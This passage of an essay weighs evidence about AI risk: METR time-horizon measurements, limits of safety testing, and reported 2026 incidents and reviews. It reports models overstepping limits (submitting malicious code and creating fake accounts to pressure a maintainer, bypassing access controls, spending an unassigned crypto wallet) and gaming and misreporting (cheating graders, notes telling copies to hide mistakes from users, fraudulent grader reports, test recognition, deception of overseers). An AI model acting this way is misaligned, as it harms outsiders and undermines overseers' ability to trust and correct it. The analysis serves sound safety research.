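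Witkin's other main criticism is of how METR measured the time people take to do the tasks. In its main group of tasks, METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people found through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which could reward slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own software, its engineers were five to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. A "12-hour task" might therefore take someone who knows the project well between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

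In a January post (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors accepted that people read too much precision into the horizons and that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, but defended the growth rate. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

Witkin replies that the errors may not be equal, because expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. This is a good objection, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at four minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Suppose the human times are too long by a factor of two for four-minute tasks and by a factor of ten for 12-hour tasks.

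| | March 2023 | February 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimates | 4 minutes | 12 hours | 180-fold | 4.7 months |
| Corrected, on these assumptions | 2 minutes | 72 minutes | 36-fold | 6.8 months |

This correction makes the horizon of Opus 4.6 much less impressive, but rapid growth remains. The growth would disappear only if the times for long tasks were inflated 180 times as much as those for short ones. The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks had no measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

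Some evidence from outside software supports the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer by sight, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different levels. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The data for many of these fields were less reliable than METR's own.

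Data from inside AI companies suggest that models are less capable on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures from OpenAI and Google with an estimate of what the best models would have scored on METR's tasks in September. The estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work by its staff and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

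However, Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a broader index of AI capability rather than from a METR measurement. The 80% horizon that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May was 3.1 hours. Critics also objected that some of the staff's tasks may be impossible, and even a few impossible tasks would greatly shorten the measured horizon. For example, an agent with the curve given above for Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, it would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of about seven minutes or less, so its measured horizon would shrink tenfold even though its ability was the same.

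Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to treat a METR horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. Real assignments may be unclear, depend on other people or need much more than 80% reliability.

### From a score to a claim about danger

Even an accurate test score supports a conclusion about danger only if the test measures the right thing, the testers drew out the model's best performance, and the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

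A test can measure less than its name suggests. An AI might pass a test of "self-replication" by copying its files to an unguarded computer, but to survive in the real world it would also have to pay for computing power and avoid detection for months. Similarly, a single mistake rarely carries a penalty in METR's tasks, but in a real hacking attempt it may alert the defenders. A long time horizon on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an AI could carry out a long secret attack.

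Equal increases in score also don't mean equal increases in ability. The 50% horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If ability grew in proportion to hours, that one release would have improved AI more than all earlier research combined.

Tests are especially bad at measuring rare failures. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. By the same reasoning, showing that a model does something catastrophic less than once in a million uses would take about three million realistic trials without a failure.

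A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would to get the best performance out of the model. The model needs software that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and try again after an error. METR first adjusts this software on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the main test and checks whether the model had enough computation to finish.

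AI agents sometimes cheat on a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which makes their scores too high. METR looks for cheating with language models and keyword searches, and people then review the suspicious attempts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately hide what it can do. Developers and outside testers have found that recent models often notice when a situation is artificial, and that this can change their behaviour. METR concluded from GPT-5's reasoning that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about whether the results might be misleading, so its confidence depended partly on the company's word.

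More tests don't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model is badly behaved, meaning that it misbehaves in 30% of the situations it believes are real but never in a test it recognises. Suppose too that such a model recognises 90% of tests, and that a well-behaved model passes every one. If the badly behaved model recognises each test independently of the others, its chance of passing 100 of them is

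(1 − 0.10 × 0.30)^100 ≈ 5%

A clean record should then lower the testers' suspicion from 20% to about 1%. But if all the tests share a feature that reveals they are tests, the badly behaved model recognises them all and always passes, so a clean record should leave the testers' suspicion at 20%. Testers therefore gain more from making tests varied and realistic than from running more of the same kind.

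### Tests of today's models as evidence about later ones

Using a test of an existing model to draw conclusions about a later one requires a bridging assumption, a claim about how the two are connected. One such assumption is that a measured trend will continue. For example, the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double about 2.6 times to grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours. That would happen around September 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in the middle of 2028 at the older rate of about seven months. METR's original extrapolation in 2025 gave 2030.

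Longer extrapolations depend heavily on small changes in the rate. Starting from 27 hours and 3.6 months per doubling, three years would produce these horizons:

| How the doubling time changes | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | About 2 working years |
| No change | About 14 working years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Infinite |

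An infinite horizon makes sense in principle, because an AI that could do everything people can do wouldn't start to fail at any particular task length. But METR says there is little data on how the doubling time will change. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, varying only the assumption about that change can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

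It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among a team, but can divide most year-long software projects into pieces that take a few weeks. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take a person two months.

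Forecasting dangerous behaviour requires assuming that a model's tendencies stay much the same as its abilities grow. Sceptics assume this when they take good behaviour today as evidence that later systems will be safe, and so do concerned people when they take a current model's misbehaviour as a warning about stronger ones. Either group could be wrong, because developers change their training methods and a more capable model has options that a weaker one lacked.

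### Failures that may appear only in systems too strong to test

Many concerned people reject that assumption in one important case. Suppose an AI has goals that conflict with its developers' and understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they knew. It then has a reason to behave well only until it is strong enough to resist them successfully. In 2014 Nick Bostrom called the change from cooperating to resisting a "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that safety methods have to work the first time they are used on a system able to overpower people, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Testers can't safely give a system a real chance to take over the world to see what it does.

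Sceptics reply that this makes the claim impossible to refute, because misbehaviour is taken to confirm the danger, while a model that behaves well may be hiding its intentions. Bayes' rule shows when this complaint is justified. Suppose someone thinks a line of AI systems has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a 40% chance of misbehaving in tests if it is dangerous but only 10% if it is safe. Misbehaviour should raise their estimate of the danger to 80%, and good behaviour should lower it to 40%. They can say that good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, but they can't consistently treat both results as evidence of danger. Someone who thinks the tests reveal nothing about danger should ignore the failures as well as the successes.

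A claim that is hard to test can still be true, and the belief that people will keep control of much more capable AI systems is just as hard to test.

Models are unlikely to become perfect at hiding their goals in a single step. If the concerned are right, some weaker models should therefore try to deceive their developers before they are good at it, and testers should catch them. Such attempts should become more common as models get better at long-term planning, unless developers find a way to prevent them. If several generations of capable planners make no such attempts, even in tests they don't recognise as tests, that should lower people's estimates of the danger. Comparing generations is more informative if researchers also measure how often each model recognises a test. If better-disguised tests reveal more misbehaviour than obvious ones, and the difference grows with each generation,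 the case for concern becomes stronger.

Researchers can also have one team train a model to hide a goal and a second team try to find it without knowing what it is. There is less reason to fear that a dangerous goal would go unnoticed if the second team keeps succeeding with more capable models, and more reason if it increasingly fails. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so success would be weaker evidence than failure.

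Both sides could also use today's tests to predict how the next model will behave, and publish their predictions before its release. If the predictions hold through several large increases in capability, it would be more reasonable to assume that models' tendencies persist as they become more capable. Sceptics could then rely more on a record of good behaviour, and the concerned more on a record of bad behaviour. However, even a long run of correct predictions would cover only models that had no realistic chance of taking control.

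## Incidents and outside reviews read in opposite ways

In 2026, several AI models broke the rules of a test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Each side could then cite these incidents, as well as scores and theories.

### A hacking test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AI agents in a routine hacking test had acted against real people and organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software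 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concluded that the attempt did no real-world harm but was a serious incident.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the worst run in a simulation to find out why it happened (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually needed only about four of these to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

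Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

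Anthropic's analysis of separate incidents found the same bias, so the developer and the testers largely agree about what went wrong. They disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or the models may have noticed that they were in a test. AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios:

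| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that this might be a test of its alignment. Anthropic's newer models did so much more often, so AISI can't tell how much of the improvement is real. A rough calculation shows how much test recognition would have to explain. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. To get down to 0.3%, it would have to recognise this share of the tests:

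1 − 0.3% / 60% = 99.5%

That is possible, because all the scenarios ran in the same kind of simulator and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Better-disguised tests could show whether it is true. If they reduced recognition to half, a model that had only learned to spot tests should attack in about 30% of runs, and one with better training far less often.

To someone concerned about AI, the most worrying pattern is that attacks at first became more common as models became more capable. The rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, and from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32% for OpenAI's later models. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fake. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5's mostly cited harm or the rules. Motivated reasoning can also hide misconduct.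 Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

A sceptic can blame the test. Cyber Daily reports that AISI set up the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and did not think it necessary to tell the models not to deceive people. AISI also gave the models internet access and turned off some safety filters. We may learn little about how an agent would behave in an office by giving it an impossible puzzle in a kind of exercise where the people are often invented.

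This explains the original run better than the replays, where Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the maintainer was real. But AISI has shown the behaviour only in hacking exercises. The faulty set-up would no longer be a good explanation if Mythos 5 also broke clear rules during everyday tasks it could complete honestly, while the sceptical reading would look much stronger if it very rarely did so.

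### OpenAI's published cases

In September 2026 OpenAI published its first six reports under a new framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, Forlini counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

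In one case, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its written reasoning had included doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet nobody had given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Global Market News' *OpenAI Model Told Itself It Was ‘Freed’ From Human Control* (2026) describes copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that left notes telling later copies to hide mistakes from the user.

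OpenAI treats these incidents as individual failures to fix, and warns that they don't show how often its models misbehave. It has tightened security, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

Yoshua Bengio suspects a deeper cause, which is that automated graders can miss cheating during training, and so reward it and make it more likely next time. Bengio was writing about the Hugging Face attack, but the hospital case fits his account, because the grader marked some of the model's answers wrong and others right. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model working as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports.

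Sceptics can answer that 19 cases mean little unless we know how many tasks the models carried out. The first six all happened during training or evaluation, and none caused a catastrophe. OpenAI's disclosures don't give a rate, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some figures for Claude models. A search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and no others of similar or worse severity.

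These figures can make misbehaviour look either common or extremely rare. Anthropic found three of the four incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, or one per 47,000. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 broke the limits in about one run in five. Both figures are correct, but Anthropic counted only break-ins across many models and tests, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action by one model in a badly designed test.

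Anthropic's search could also have missed incidents. An earlier search left out the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light in August. In the wider search, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter had flagged. It found the known incidents again, which suggests it would catch similar ones but is weaker evidence that it would catch misconduct that looks legitimate.

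To interpret OpenAI's cases, it would therefore help most to know how often its models misbehave on comparable tasks and roughly how many cases its monitoring misses. To test Bengio's explanation, OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, one with the faulty graders and one with better ones. If the model with better graders rarely cheated, even on new kinds of task, the problem would look like an ordinary engineering fault. If it cheated nearly as often as the other, people worried about AI would have good reason to think the problem goes deeper than the graders.

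### Was Mythos overhyped?

People also disagreed about what Anthropic's models could do. In April 2026 Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat such announcements as advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes someone who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate it. Even Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarming video about the model, gave a 50% chance that people had overstated its abilities in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

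Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the two sides were partly talking about different abilities, both of which an attacker needs. One is finding flaws in software, and the other is exploiting a known flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some sceptics had reason to report that the two models were about equal, because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

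It was harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to use the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on searching.

Sceptics could cite curl, widely used software that people and AI tools had already checked thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But this is weak evidence about other software, because if curl had only one or two flaws left, an excellent tool and a mediocre one would get nearly the same result.

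Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding software flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws matter. A Cisco executive made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). These advantages could matter a great deal in practice because people have to check the AI's reports. To measure the improvement properly, researchers would need to give old and new models the same software and the same budget.

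### Low risk, but a weak case for safety

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It reasoned, among other things, that the models probably couldn't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop some of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

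METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Sceptics and people concerned about AI can therefore both quote METR accurately to support their views.

The findings are consistent because a catastrophe of this kind requires several things at once:

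risk = P(the model is capable of it) × P(it tries, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

Suppose the reviewers think there is at most a 0.1% chance that current models are capable enough. They can't say whether a capable model would try in 1% of cases or 50%, and they give the safeguards a 50% chance of failing. The risk is then at most

0.1% × 50% × 50% = 0.025%

which is low despite the large uncertainty about what the model would try to do. Now suppose a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk is somewhere between 0.25% and 12.5%, so the uncertainty matters a lot.

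The review is therefore good evidence that models were safe in mid-2026, but not that Anthropic knows how to keep more capable ones safe. How worrying this is depends on how hard someone expects that problem to be. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the company looks great to people who think its approaches can solve the problem, while people who think the problem is well beyond those approaches see a grim future for everyone. More evidence that Anthropic's methods can detect misalignment would help, because it would also be relevant to later models.

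### A doubling that outsiders can't check

METR's acceleration review found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but the review is harder to judge because so much of its evidence is secret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

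When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling at Anthropic.

As Lorica notes, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively concludes that AI has already caused much of it. Das's main disagreement with Amodei is over whether AI can improve itself beyond human control without more chips and data, which Das doubts. Das's argument looks weaker if METR is right, but it could still hold, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing and might limit progress later.

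Published reactions differed greatly. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the review is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra reasons that better methods are only one source of progress and computation is another, so methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and computation contribute equally, and only labour has sped up, then

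speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)²

which gives a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

This estimate depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. If the acceleration were 1.4, the same reasoning would give a labour speed-up of only about threefold, before adjusting for harder problems. Anthropic's staff say AI speeds them up about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate, but people's reports of their own productivity have often been wrong.

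Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more limited conclusion. The review convinced him that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he thinks it "could go either way" whether progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

Lorica considers the main finding significant but points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz thinks METR's data on unreleased models refute the sceptical view, based only on released models, that there was one jump, with Mythos, but no lasting change of pace. He says this view was valid before the review, although he always doubted it. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just found what they expected.

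*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), another critique, objects mainly to what Anthropic told the public. In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private report, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so "about two" would have been a fairer summary.

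The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. Both sides can also quote METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

Outsiders will be able to check part of the main finding when Anthropic releases the models that METR saw. If independent testers find the same faster progress, the index will be more credible. They will still not know how much of the acceleration AI caused, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its view.

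### Judging from different evidence

People who disagree about these cases have often seen different evidence. Company staff can examine records of what their models did, and some use models that nobody outside has tried. Reviewers see only what the company or its contract allows. For the misalignment review, METR's team worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For the acceleration review, METR saw much more, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

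The public sees the least of the evidence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, far more than either company had described publicly. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted acceleration report.

According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But the redactions leave the public to decide how far to trust METR, which depends on how likely METR would have been to report a doubling if there hadn't been one. If it would almost never have done so, the report is strong evidence even without the missing details.

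Before the acceleration review appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, too small and too dependent on the company's permission to be an effective check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. But it took no payment for the acceleration review, and its reviews include findings that embarrass Anthropic. The social ties could distort its judgement in either direction, since many people at Anthropic are worried about AI.

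Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that secrecy does more harm in assessments of AI risk than in an ordinary audit. An accountant applies agreed rules to a company's books, but there are no agreed rules for assessing whether an AI might escape human control. Researchers can't develop such rules if they have to accept conclusions without seeing the evidence.

Equal access to the evidence would not remove all the disagreement. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic had seen much of the redacted evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it, while Cotra and Davidson drew different conclusions from the same public report. Equal access would help most with questions of fact, such as how often models break rules and how much AI speeds up research. Das and Amodei disagree about the speedup, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence that METR found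 most useful for estimating it.
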